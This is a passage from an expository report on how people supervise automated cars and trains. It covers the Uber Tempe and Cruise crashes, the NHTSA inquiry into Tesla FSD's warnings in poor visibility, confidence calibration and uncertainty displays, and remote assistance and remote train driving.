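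Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before any emergency braking, so that false alarms would not cause violent manoeuvres. During that second, the software checked the hazard and Uber relied on the operator to take over if necessary. But the software gave no alert when the second began, so the operator did not know that the car was waiting. If the software could not avoid a crash within its braking limits after the second was over, it did not brake hard to soften the impact.

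The car's braking was both delayed and limited. Based on the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the woman and travelling at 70 km/h when it recognised the emergency. If it had immediately braked at the software's limit of 7 m/s², it would have hit her at about 28 km/h instead of 63. But a second limit let the braking increase by only 5 m/s² per second, so even without the delay the car would have hit her at about 50 km/h. The police estimated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, and braking that hard immediately would in theory have stopped it just in time.

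### What the operator and the company did

The operator needed to recognise the danger about three seconds before the impact, assuming she took 1.5 seconds to react and then braked at 7 m/s². She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34 percent of the time looking towards the bottom of the centre console, once for 26.5 seconds without a break.

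The operator would probably have seen the pedestrian if she had been watching the road. In a test under the same lighting, a police officer driving the car could see a colleague in dark clothing from 194 metres away. The officer was driving very slowly and knew whom to look for, so this distance overstates how far an ordinary driver would see. But the view was clear for the full 5.6 seconds, and the NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity.

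The operator had completed the same route 73 times in automated mode. About 19 minutes before the impact, the system alerted her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But it alerted her to the pedestrian only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. A few months before the crash, Uber had replaced its two-person crews with single operators. A new tablet had made it easier to record unusual events, and having one operator per car allowed the company to run more test cars. The remaining operator had to record events as well as watch the road, and there was no second crew member to notice if the operator used a phone.

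Uber had a camera pointed at the operator but rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so only after someone had reported a possible violation. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed this operator's videos before the crash. Uber also switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic braking whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. When Volvo simulated 20 variations of the crash, its factory system avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed perfectly working sensors, but independent track tests also found that the system could avoid such a crash or make it much less severe.

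The operator who watched television at the wheel was an extreme case, and her behaviour was arguably misconduct that is weak evidence about vigilance, but the problem was not confined to her. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber's infrequent checks caught 18 operators breaking its phone rules. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. The company had told operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, believing this would keep them vigilant, but it did little to check whether they did.

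When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again and monitored the operators' attention in real time. The person in the driver's seat watched the road, while the other recorded events and also kept watch. Uber also limited the cars to 40 km/h, kept Volvo's safety systems on and removed the one-second delay. The new software retained an object's earlier positions when it reclassified the object. According to the NTSB, the changes to staffing and monitoring only began to address the failures of oversight. Robotaxi services such as Waymo's have since removed the on-board supervisor from their driverless trips.

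### Which of a train driver's tasks become monitoring?

A train driver in GoA2 supervises the system much as the Tempe operator was meant to. Lo and colleagues, who measured trust in automated trains in a simulation in Utrecht, also report an analysis of how the driver's work would change. It starts from the tasks of staff on X52 Regina trains on Sweden's Iron Ore Line, where drivers still drive by hand, and uses published research and European operating principles to work out what GoA2 would alter.

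| Task | Driver in GoA1 | Driver in GoA2 |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating and braking | Controls the train by hand | Monitors, takes over after a fault |
| Stopping at stations | Brakes by hand | Monitors the automatic stop |
| Recovering from delays | Adjusts the speed | Monitors the system's new speed profile |
| Watching for obstacles | Watches while driving | Watches while monitoring the system |
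| Unexpected events | Reacts directly | Recognises the problem, then overrides the system |

The driver thus hands over the tasks that used to require constant action but keeps the ones that arise without warning. The analysis predicts that this will cause underload (too little to do to stay alert), fatigue, falling vigilance and slower reactions to failures. It also predicts that some drivers will hesitate to hand over control because they distrust the system, and that others will take it back too late because they trust it too much. A confusing display could leave a driver unsure who is driving (mode confusion).

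Loss of skill is easiest to see in bad conditions. In autumn, crushed leaves make the rails slippery, and drivers compensate by braking earlier and accelerating more gently. In GoA2, the system itself normally limits the braking force. A driver with little practice at braking by hand may still have to take over when the automation fails on slippery rails.

The most worrying prediction for obstacle detection comes from earlier work cited in the analysis, which suggests that GoA2 drivers concentrate more on the train's systems and less on the track while the train drives itself between stations. Automatic driving at this grade does not require obstacle detection, so the driver may be the only one watching for a person on the line. In that case, the driver must act without waiting to see whether the system responds. If the railway adds a detector, drivers may take the absence of an alert to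 mean the track is clear and look at it even less.

These are predictions from a desk study. The study observed drivers at work in GoA1, not GoA2, and calls for expert workshops or field observations to check its results. It cites studies in which drivers reported more fatigue during long periods of monitoring and performed worse, but it did not measure these effects itself.

Drivers reported little change in workload in the Utrecht simulation. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated it 3.3 with ordinary trains and 3.0 with automated ones in the delay scenario, and 3.0 and 3.2 in the disruption scenario. These ratings neither confirm nor refute the prediction of underload, because only three to six drivers gave a rating in each condition, the disruption runs lasted half an hour, and nobody simulated the hours of uneventful running in which boredom would set in. The simulation also included no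 emergencies, so it could not show whether drivers reacted more slowly. The case for falling vigilance in GoA2 therefore depends on other experiments, and loss of skill remains a plausible expectation.

### Can driver monitoring bring attention back?

Carmakers try to keep drivers attentive by monitoring them. The simplest method measures steering torque, the twisting force the driver applies to the wheel. If the sensor registers none for some time, the car reminds the driver to hold the wheel. But the sensor may register almost nothing when a driver holds the wheel lightly on a straight road, and a driver can apply torque while looking at a phone.

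*A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* reports interviews with users of Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Beta. One user sometimes forgot to nudge the wheel while listening to music or talking on the phone, and said the car would "beep, and then it'll kick you out". Another found it hard to show the car that their hands were on the wheel without accidentally switching Autopilot off. Because a weak nudge does not register and a strong one disengages the automation, some drivers may learn to apply the right force, which is a different skill from watching the road.

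A camera facing the driver can measure attention more directly. It tracks the head and eyes, and software estimates whether the driver is looking at the road. If the driver looks away for too long, the car usually shows a light or message first and then sounds an alert. If the driver still does not respond, the car may slow down or switch the automation off. Switching it off is a questionable last step because it gives control to a driver the system has just classified as inattentive.

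Estimating gaze is also prone to error. Participants in the Leeds simulator wore eye-tracking glasses, but the researchers still had people review the video whenever the data showed no glance at a hazard, because a calibration error could have put the measured gaze in the wrong place. A car has no one to check its estimates, and it will give false alarms if it alerts drivers too readily or late ones if it waits too long.

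The Tempe data show how much depends on this setting. In the nearly three minutes before the crash, the operator looked down 23 times, seven of them for at least three seconds, so a three-second alarm would have sounded about seven times. The last alarm would have come around three seconds before the impact, leaving barely enough time to brake. The earlier alarms would have been more useful if somebody had acted on them, for example by ordering the operator to stop driving.

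Monitoring can therefore get people to look up, which is a large improvement for someone watching television, but there is much less evidence that it makes them ready to act. In the experiments by Victor and colleagues, reminders got drivers to look up, as a monitoring system is meant to, and 21 drivers still crashed with their eyes on the object. Lee and colleagues did not test driver monitoring, but their results suggest the same problem. Drivers looked at real hazards equally early in both modes, so a camera that checked only gaze would have missed the delay of up to a second in their reactions.

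Trains have long had a similar device, the vigilance pedal, which a driver must press regularly to show that they are still responsive. A driver can do this from habit without noticing a person on the track. Lo and colleagues report that the pedals are sometimes used to maintain attention, but that research still finds problems with drivers' awareness of the situation and readiness to respond.

Victor and colleagues conclude that designers should either build automation that does not rely on the driver or make it unmistakable that the driver must stay active. A team including de Winter of Delft University of Technology goes further, arguing that people are probably inadequate supervisors of today's driving automation. In a simulator study with 91 people, the team tested the reverse arrangement, in which the person drives, an eye tracker checks for distraction, and the computer takes control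 only when needed. The backup can also be left unannounced, so that drivers have less reason to rely on it. A railway could likewise let the driver drive and have the detector brake only if the driver does not respond to an obstacle, much as Siemens Mobility plans for its emergency braking assistant. The driver would then stay in practice, and if the detector missed an obstacle, the railway would be no worse off than it is today, as long as the driver kept watching the track.

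## Do warnings, uncertainty displays and explanations help?

In most supervised vehicles, the person is still the backup for the machine. Nobody can watch a road or track with full attention for hours, so supervisors would benefit from knowing when a failure is most likely. The system can warn them that its sensors are degraded, show continuously how uncertain it is, or show what it has detected and why. But this information usually comes from the same sensors and software that the person is supervising, so it can fail when the person most needs it.

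### How degradation detection works

Degradation detection is a system's own check on whether its sensors are still producing usable data. This check is needed in addition to obstacle detection because an obstacle detector may report nothing both when the road is empty and when thick fog hides cars and pedestrians from the camera.

The software can tell fog from an empty road by measuring blur and contrast, or by checking whether it still finds things that should be visible, such as lane markings. Developers can also train a classifier on images labelled as clear or degraded. Each method produces a score. If the score stays on the wrong side of a threshold for long enough, the car alerts the driver, slows down or hands over control.

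Perception errors are easier to catch with a second type of sensor. If the radar reports a vehicle 80 metres ahead and the cameras report none, one of them is wrong, and the software can alert the driver without working out which. In a car with only cameras, the software has to find the error from the images alone. A train could also use its digital map, which lists the signals and masts along the line. If the software stopped detecting masts more than 100 metres away, the railway would have a direct measurement of the perception system's range.

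Software that detects degraded perception also misses some problems and raises false alarms. A low sun between two buildings may blind a camera for half a second, and alerting the driver each time would soon become annoying. Developers can make the software wait to see whether the problem lasts, but this delays the warning while the car keeps moving.

Suppose glare blinds the cameras of a car travelling at 100 km/h when a stationary vehicle is 150 metres ahead. If the software alerts the driver three seconds later, the car is by then 67 metres from the vehicle. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 7 m/s² needs about 97 metres to stop, so the car hits the vehicle at about 74 km/h. If the alert had come after one second, the driver could have stopped 25 metres short of the vehicle.

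### Nine crashes in glare, fog and dust

The best-documented case of missing warnings involves Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD). Despite its name, FSD is a level 2 system, so the driver must watch the road constantly. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began investigating FSD in October 2024 after four reported crashes in poor visibility. On 18 March 2026 it upgraded the inquiry to an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The inquiry now covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026).

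FSD relies entirely on cameras. Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021 and developed its system for detecting degraded camera visibility as part of that change. In the crashes that NHTSA reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, such as glare and airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers to the agency revealed more crashes in similar conditions. In each, FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

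The car did not react to the vehicle ahead, and the drivers got no timely warning that it might not. At 100 km/h, the driver in the earlier example would need an alert at least 3.5 seconds before reaching a stationary vehicle to stop in time, so an alert immediately before the crash comes too late.

On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 questions in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026). The agency writes that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired FSD, or that it was up to them to intervene. It also asks why Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024, and whether Tesla tested the effect on drivers.

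A quieter alert could make sense, because drivers will learn to ignore a chime that sounds at every harmless flash of sun. But a silent yellow message reaches only drivers who look at the screen, and those who most need it may be looking at neither the screen nor the road. The fatal crash, in November 2023, happened before the change. NHTSA has not said whether the change contributed to any of the other crashes.

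What drivers have already heard about a system may also affect how seriously they take its warnings. The letter quotes 15 public statements by Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, and asks whether each is accurate. In one, Musk wrote that FSD "can operate in all conditions", in reply to a post that said it struggled in fog, rain and direct sunlight. In separate correspondence, NHTSA objected that a Tesla feature encouraged over-reliance by promoting FSD to drowsy or otherwise impaired drivers.

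### Tesla's account and the missing mileage

Tesla started work on an update to its degradation detection on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA is concerned that the updated system still fails to detect poor visibility or warn drivers properly. In March 2026 the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

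Tesla also claims that "direct photon-counting" eliminates the degradation that glare causes. It said so on an earnings call in April 2025, which NHTSA cites in the document that closed the first stage of the inquiry. The agency has since asked Tesla for a technical description, test results and an assessment of whether the feature would have helped in each crash. Even if that claim is true, fog and dust can still stop light from the vehicle ahead from reaching the camera at all.

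One document Tesla handed over is titled "Radar Saves Us". NHTSA considers it particularly relevant to the limitations of a camera-only system and has asked for the emails, meeting notes and test records behind it. The contents are not public, and the title alone doesn't show that Tesla's engineers believed radar would have prevented these crashes.

The figure of nine crashes may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that occurred with FSD engaged, and the agency believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents that may be related.

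Even a complete count of crashes would not give a crash rate. NHTSA has asked for Tesla's monthly mileage in each driving mode, but it would need the mileage in fog to calculate how risky FSD is there. The nine crashes don't show whether FSD does worse than human drivers, who also crash in fog and glare. The crashes also don't show how often FSD's warnings work, because a driver who gets an alert in time and slows down doesn't appear in a crash report. The agency has therefore also asked how many correct detections, misses and false alarms two versions of the degradation detection produced, which would be better evidence about the warnings than crash counts.

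Tesla's answers were due on 12 August 2026, but on 6 August NHTSA granted more time for some of them (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, 2026). A timeline in Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) runs to mid-October and lists neither a recall nor an end to the inquiry.

### Why a score of 95 percent does not mean 95 percent right

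A warning is either on or off, but a display could continuously show the confidence score that a detector produces for each object it reports. "Person, 95 percent" can be read as a 95 percent chance that a person is there only if someone has checked that detections with that score are correct about 95 percent of the time.

The score comes from a formula that converts the network's raw output to a number between 0 and 1. For a single class such as "person", a common choice is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z is the raw output. If z is 3, the score is 0.95, but the formula doesn't ensure that 95 out of 100 detections with this score are correct. Training may even push the scores too high, because making z larger for images the network already gets right can still reduce the training error.

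To check the scores, a developer runs the detector on images it was not trained on, groups the detections by score and counts how many in each group are correct. The table shows made-up results for 1,000 detections.

| Score | Detections | Average score | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 to 100% | 600 | 96% | 510 | 85% |
| 70 to 90% | 250 | 80% | 160 | 64% |
| 50 to 70% | 150 | 60% | 66 | 44% |

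This detector is overconfident in every row, by 11 percentage points in the first and 16 in the others. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap weighted by the number of detections, is 13 points. The scores are still useful for ranking detections, since those with higher scores are more often correct. The developer can also adjust the scores, for instance by displaying 85 percent wherever the detector's score is about 96.

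But the correction holds only for conditions like those in the test images. Suppose 1,000 detections have a corrected score of 85 percent. Of these, 900 come from clear weather, where 90 percent are right, and 100 come from fog, where 40 percent are right. Overall, 850 are right, so the score is correct on average, but in fog it is 45 points too high.

The table also leaves out every person the detector missed. A missed person has no box or score on the screen, so a supervisor who looks only at the scores will see nothing unusual. Confidence scores help a driver decide whether to believe a detection but are much less help in deciding whether the track is clear.

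### When the detector meets something new

Confidence scores are hardest to correct for unfamiliar objects and scenes, because the developer has no test images of them. A network trained to distinguish people, cars and cyclists learns boundaries between those classes. Something absent from its training data, such as a person carrying a mattress, may fall far from all the training examples but also far from any boundary, and so get a high score for the wrong class. Or it may get a low score for every class, so the detector reports nothing.

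One remedy is to measure separately how familiar the input is. The skin cancer system that Ventura and colleagues used compares, layer by layer, how the network processes a new image with how it processed the most similar training images. If the image resembles one group of examples in the early layers and a different group in the later ones, the system gives it a low reliability score. One image scored 98 out of 100 for melanoma but only 11 for reliability, so someone who saw just the first number would have thought the result almost certain.

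A low reliability score means that there is less evidence the prediction is right, not that the prediction is wrong. The method can also give a high score to a wrong prediction. If a network has learned to ignore thin objects, it may fail to distinguish a fallen cable on the track from ordinary empty track, and the familiarity score will be high.

### What uncertainty displays do to drivers

*Presenting System Uncertainty in Automotive UIs for Supporting Trust Calibration in Autonomous Driving* (Helldin, Falkman and colleagues, 2013) describes an early test of such a display in a driving simulator. In snowy conditions, one group of the 59 Swedish drivers saw a continuous indication of how well the car could drive itself. On average, they took control faster when they needed to than the group without the display, although they spent more time looking away from the road. They also trusted the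 car less.

The study interprets the lower trust as better calibration. This is plausible in snow, but trust ratings and the car's reliability are measured on different scales, so the ratings alone can't show that calibration improved. The faster take-overs are stronger evidence.

Drivers can safely look away more only if the display is accurate. In a simulator, researchers decide when the automation will struggle and can make the display match. A real car has to predict this, which raises all the problems described above. Suppose, for illustration, that drivers without a display catch 80 percent of failures. With a display, they catch 95 percent of the failures it indicates in advance, but only 50 percent of the rest, because they have got used to looking away. If the display indicates 90 percent of failures, drivers catch about 90 percent overall. If it indicates 60 percent, they catch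 77 percent, and the car would be safer without it. With these numbers, the display improves safety only if it indicates more than two-thirds of failures.

*Automation Transparency* (2019), by Kunze, Summerskill and colleagues, later reported similar benefits, but also drawbacks. Drivers in a simulator worked on a visual search task while a display showed them a stylised heartbeat and a number that changed with the system's uncertainty. The display helped them adjust how much they watched the road and made their take-overs safer, but it also increased their workload and made them worse at the search task. Worse search performance hardly matters for a driver whose only job is to supervise, but a display that takes attention still draws it away from the view through the windscreen.

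Aviation research has found a similar effect. McGuirl and Sarter (2006) had 30 instructor pilots fly simulated approaches with an aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half knew only how reliable the aid was overall, while the others also saw its current confidence. The second group had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice and was more likely to reverse a response that wasn't working. Like train drivers, these pilots were trained professionals, but they had an active decision to make, whereas a train driver may see a display that hardly changes for weeks.

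People may stop noticing a reliability indicator that is always on display. In the experiment for *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration*, 116 people used a simulated drone to inspect roads for potholes, and the drone's reliability varied with the weather. *Selectively Providing Reliance Calibration Cues With Reliance Prediction* (Fukuchi and Yamada, 2023) reports that participants who relied on the drone too much kept doing so even though an indicator showed its reliability throughout. An additional signal at the right moment did change their behaviour.

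Fukuchi and Yamada therefore tried to show confidence only when it would make a difference. They used a task unrelated to transport. In each of 60 rounds, people decided whether to type the characters in a distorted image themselves or leave them to an AI that was right half the time. A second model predicted how likely the person was to use the AI with and without seeing its confidence. For example, suppose the AI had a 90 percent chance of success. If showing its confidence would raise the person's probability of using it from 60 to 85 percent, the system would show it, because the gap between that probability and the AI's chance of success would shrink from 30 points to 5. If the person's probability of using the AI was already 88 percent, the system could leave the confidence out.

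People's decisions got worse as the number of cues fell when the cues came at random moments, but the number made little difference with selected cues. Only 52 people tested the selected cues, and the comparison group came from an earlier round of the study, so some of the difference may be due to who took part. The model also learned from people's choices about whether to use the AI, but a driver who agrees with the automation makes no visible choice.

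Fukuchi and Yamada converted the AI's confidence into an estimated chance of success, but in a pilot test for this study, people made better decisions with the unconverted confidence. This was probably because the estimated chance was nearly always close to 0 or 100 percent, while the confidence was spread more evenly. Even an accurate probability may therefore be a poor guide if people can't see the differences that matter.

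### Showing what the car has detected, and why

A display can show the detections themselves instead of a number, as boxes on a camera image or small figures on a map of the surroundings. A supervisor can compare these with the view through the windscreen and find a specific error, such as a pedestrian without a box. This is hard because the supervisor has to notice that something is missing. Müller's participants could do this with still images side by side, but a driver has to look back and forth between the screen and a moving scene. In fog, the driver may not be able to see the undetected pedestrian either.

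*Effects of Semantic Segmentation Visualization on Trust, Situation Awareness, and Cognitive Load in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Eder and colleagues, 2021) tested coloured overlays on people, vehicles and other parts of the road scene in two online studies, one using a simulated drive with 32 participants and the other a real recording with 41. The overlays improved participants' awareness of the situation without much mental effort. But participants were watching videos and couldn't take over, so the studies don't show whether the overlays would help anyone brake sooner.

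Häuslschmid, von Bülow and colleagues (2017) compared several ways of showing how an automated car interprets the traffic around it, and a miniature model of the surroundings increased trust the most. This is useful for a manufacturer whose customers trust the car too little, but it may make matters worse for a supervisor who already trusts the car too much. A convincing picture of twenty correctly detected cars gives the supervisor little information about whether the system has missed a cyclist.

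A system can also explain its actions. In *Why Did My Car Just Do That?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2015) had 64 people drive a simulated car that sometimes braked by itself and announced this in advance. Drivers who heard only what the car was doing ("The car is braking") drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason ("Obstacle ahead") drove better and preferred this message. Drivers who heard both drove most safely, but liked the combined message less. A short reason seems to help because drivers can check it by looking up. But a car can announce an obstacle only if it has detected one, so these messages don't help when the car misses an obstacle.

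The detector's own behavior is harder to explain. A common method, the saliency map, highlights the pixels that most influenced the result. The map in the skin cancer system uses integrated gradients, which add up how much each pixel affects the output as a blank image gradually turns into the real one. If the highlighted pixels are on a pedestrian's legs, the detector probably used the legs. But the map does not show whether the detector would still find the pedestrian in a long coat, and a supervisor on a moving train has no time to consider that question.

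Ventura and colleagues cite earlier studies in which explanations increased trust without reliably improving decisions. They also note that having people make their own judgement before seeing the AI's advice reduced over-reliance in earlier research. This is impractical for a driver, but an assessor could mark the people in a recording before switching on the detector's boxes.

### Does it help to explain the limitations in advance?

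The simplest measure is to tell people what the system is bad at before they use it. Ventura and colleagues tested this outside transport, by varying how they introduced their skin cancer system to lay people in Britain. One group saw no examples of predictions. Three other groups saw two examples each, with the AI confident in both, neither or one of them. A fifth group saw one confident and one unconfident example, and also learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph of the same skin could greatly change the result.

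Only this last group judged individual predictions differently from the group without examples, and only in some analyses. The difference in calibration was significant in three of six analyses for trust and four of six for estimated accuracy, depending on which measure of the AI's performance was used for comparison. Ratings of trust in the system as a whole did not differ once the analysis allowed for participants' general willingness to trust AI and their previous knowledge. Seeing confident rather than unconfident examples also made no difference.

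The predictions people happened to see explained about 31 percent of the variation in how well their trust in individual predictions was calibrated, while the introduction explained about 3 percent. Participants did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which is unsurprising because they never found out which predictions were right. A driver usually learns whether the track was clear, at least when visibility is good.

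The warning in this study, that small changes in an image could matter, was also hard to apply because people could not see from a finished photograph whether such a change had affected the result. A warning is more useful to drivers if it is about something they can recognise from their seat. DeGuzman's drivers, who had learned which situations would make their automation fail, took over sooner in those situations. For the Potsdam tram, such a warning would have been that the signal detector does worse in bright sun with reflections than in rain.

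## What can a remote operator see and do?

A remote operator cannot check a warning by looking through the windscreen. Robotaxi companies rely almost entirely on remote assistance, in which the vehicle keeps driving itself, while railways are mostly testing remote driving, in which the operator controls the vehicle.

### A question about a school bus

On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was picking up pupils on the opposite side of the road. Texas law required the stop because the bus was flashing red lights and had extended its stop arms. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a question to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the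 car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. There was no crash.

In most remote assistance, the vehicle stops or slows down and sends a request, an available operator looks at the camera images and answers, and the software decides what to do with the answer. In Austin, the software correctly stopped the vehicle, but the operator's answer made the situation worse.

The NTSB is still investigating and has not said what the agent saw on the screen. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office on its inquiry into remote staff, raises the possibility that a slow connection delivered an outdated picture. That seems unlikely, because Waymo puts the typical one-way delay from its American centres at 0.15 seconds, and four other vehicles had time to pass the bus between the car's stop and the agent's answer. The agent may have misread the picture,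 or the picture may not have shown the lights and stop arms clearly.

The companies say their vehicles will not follow dangerous advice. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks act on a suggestion only if they can find a safe way to do so. Waymo's reply to the same inquiry describes a car that delayed taking a suggested route because a cyclist was about to enter it. This safeguard works when the vehicle can check the advice with its own sensors, as it could with the cyclist, but it is much weaker when the vehicle asks for help because its software can't settle the question, as with the bus.

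### How far remote staff can control the vehicle

Remote driving starts in much the same way. The vehicle gets stuck and stops, and an operator looks at the video. But the operator then has to drive using slightly delayed video, and each command takes time to reach the vehicle.

If the video and the operator's command each take 0.15 seconds to arrive, a vehicle moving at 50 km/h travels about 4 metres during the combined delay, in addition to the distance it covers while the operator reacts. At 16 km/h, the delay adds 1.3 metres. The Senate report cites research suggesting that a delay of 0.3 seconds can make remote driving dangerous, and notes that nobody has established a comparable limit for remote assistance.

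Companies therefore restrict remote driving to very low speeds or rule it out. The table shows what five of them told the inquiry.

| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | One-way delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | Give advice | Texas, Pennsylvania | Not disclosed |
| May Mobility | Suggest or approve driving choices | Michigan | 0.10 to 0.14 s, at worst 0.5 s |
| Tesla | Give advice, change the path, drive at up to 10 mph (16 km/h) | Texas, California | Not disclosed |
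| Waymo | Give advice, prompt a stopped car to creep off a fast road at 2 mph | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 0.15 s from the US, 0.25 s from abroad |
| Zoox | Give advice, suggest a path | United States | At worst 0.33 s |

Tesla describes direct control as a last resort for moving a car out of an awkward position, and the operator can take control only when the car is stationary. Waymo says it has never used its 2 mph tool outside training.

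The Senate report criticises Waymo for employing about half of its agents in the Philippines, where they need a local driving licence but not an American one. Knowing local traffic rules matters for a question about a school bus, but the agent who got that question wrong was in Michigan. The extra delay from working abroad, a tenth of a second, is also small compared with the time an agent needs to look at the scene and answer. Waymo says the total averages "a matter of seconds".

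### Errors that never reach the operator

A remote operator who answers within seconds is fast enough for a car waiting behind a bus but too slow when a pedestrian steps off the pavement, because a car at 50 km/h covers 14 metres every second. Waymo says its cars' requests for remote assistance are not meant to help avoid collisions.

Even an operator who answered instantly could help only if the car requested advice. Waymo's agents see the scene when the software sends a request, usually because it has classified the situation as ambiguous. They do not watch a car or group of cars continuously. If the software misses a person standing on the road and classifies the road as empty with high confidence, it sends no request, and the operator never sees the person.

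Suppose a car's perception software makes 100 errors and refers 60 of them to a remote operator because its confidence is low. An operator who corrects 95 percent of these would correct 57 errors and leave 43. A perfect operator would still leave 40. If the software referred 80 of the errors, the first operator would leave only 24. Referring the right cases therefore matters more than having excellent operators. But software that refers cases more readily will also refer more of the cases it got right, and operators have to review those too.

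Waymo's trouble with freeway construction sites may be an example of cars making errors without asking a remote operator for help. In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 3,900 cars because their software had failed to recognise ramp closures and construction zones, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions* (Popa, 2026) reports that three of its cars drove into a construction closure on US 101 near Burlingame on 5 November. The next day, another tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways.

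Neither report states whether any of the cars sent a request for help. If the software did not recognise the closure as unusual, it would not have sent one. Three cars entered the same closure, which suggests that they shared a weakness. If so, a larger fleet would have repeated the error more often without giving remote staff more warning.

A company could have remote operators watch all the video continuously, but this would take roughly one person per vehicle. The operators would also have to stay alert through long, uneventful drives, which people on board already find hard.

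### San Francisco, 2 October 2023

The best-known failure of this kind involved the crash of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a General Motors company. The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise, and the engineering company Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise published their reports in January 2024.

At about 9:30 p.m., a human driver hit a woman crossing a junction in central San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked but hit her too, and she ended up underneath it. It stopped, then began to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres and reaching about 12 km/h before it stopped again. She survived with serious injuries.

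The software detected the collision but classified it as a side impact, after which it was programmed to move the car out of the lane. A camera on the left side of the car showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout. The software detected her legs briefly but did not classify or track them, so it planned the car's next movement as if nobody were there. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed an impact and found out what had happened before driving on.

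Remote staff could not have prevented the dragging, because the car pulled over without waiting for approval. A few minutes later, Cruise's remote assistance centre received a 14-second video that showed the woman being hit but ended before the car dragged her. The staff therefore knew there had been a serious collision and sent colleagues to the scene, but they could not have learned about the dragging from the video.

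Cruise employees discovered the dragging overnight from longer recordings. More than 100 employees knew about it by the time the company met officials on 3 October, according to Quinn Emanuel. Its representatives played the video without pointing out the dragging, and connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits. Cruise then stopped driverless operation across the country and recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. In November 2024 it admitted filing a false report with the federal regulator and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi service a month later.

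A car could wait after a collision until a person has checked underneath and around it, but a stationary car in a fast lane may cause a second crash. Waymo told the Senate inquiry that its collision alerts should reach operators in about a tenth of a second, but that its cars will pull over with or without an operator's confirmation. In a later crash in Santa Monica, a Waymo car hit a child at low speed and stopped in its lane. The Santa Monica Daily Press article *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* reports that a remote agent first called the emergency services and only later directed the car to the kerb. By then the child had walked to the kerb herself. This order is safer for anyone who might be under the car, but one case does not show that the cars always wait.

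### Driving a train from a desk

A driverless train that stops between stations may block the line until someone moves it. Remote driving could make it unnecessary to send a driver to the train. In *Remote control concept for automated trains as a fallback system*, Cogan and Milius tested this idea with simulators in Berlin.

In the first experiment, 13 students with some knowledge of railways took over a train that had stopped because of a fault. They drove it about 9 kilometres at 40 km/h, once with a driver's desk and once with a joystick and buttons. They preferred the desk. Several asked to hear warning sounds and noise from the train, and to see the speed on the screen that showed the track.

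Cogan and Milius then built a better workstation, with a larger screen and a display that showed what had failed and what the operator should do. The second experiment had 26 participants: 7 train drivers, 11 signallers and 8 students or university staff. They watched a map of the line for two or three minutes until the system reported a sensor failure, then drove the train to a station on sight. They did this twice, once for 5 kilometres and once for 10.

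Participants liked the concept overall and found the work undemanding. On a workload scale from 0 to 100, drivers averaged 26, signallers 38 and the others 27, although these differences could easily be due to chance. Drivers were less enthusiastic than signallers and gave lower ratings to the controls and the operational information. They may have noticed the loss of the cab's sounds and movements, which signallers never had, but seven drivers are too few to tell.

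These results do not show how well anyone can spot an obstacle remotely. Cogan and Milius left out accidents and immediate dangers, and did not study the data connection. Two minutes of supervision can't reproduce the hours an operator might spend waiting. The researchers also assumed that the main camera still worked after the sensor failure. If fog or dirt had caused the failure, the operator might have had the same useless picture as the software.

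The 40 km/h limit comes from an existing German rule for driving on sight, and it makes the delay less important. A train braking at 0.8 m/s² needs about 77 metres to stop from that speed, and a delay of 0.3 seconds adds only about 3 metres. The operator's viewing distance on the screen matters more. In the German field experiments, drivers looking through the windscreen at night didn't notice a person until they were less than 60 metres away, so a remote driver with no better view would have to drive slower than 40 km/h to stop in time.

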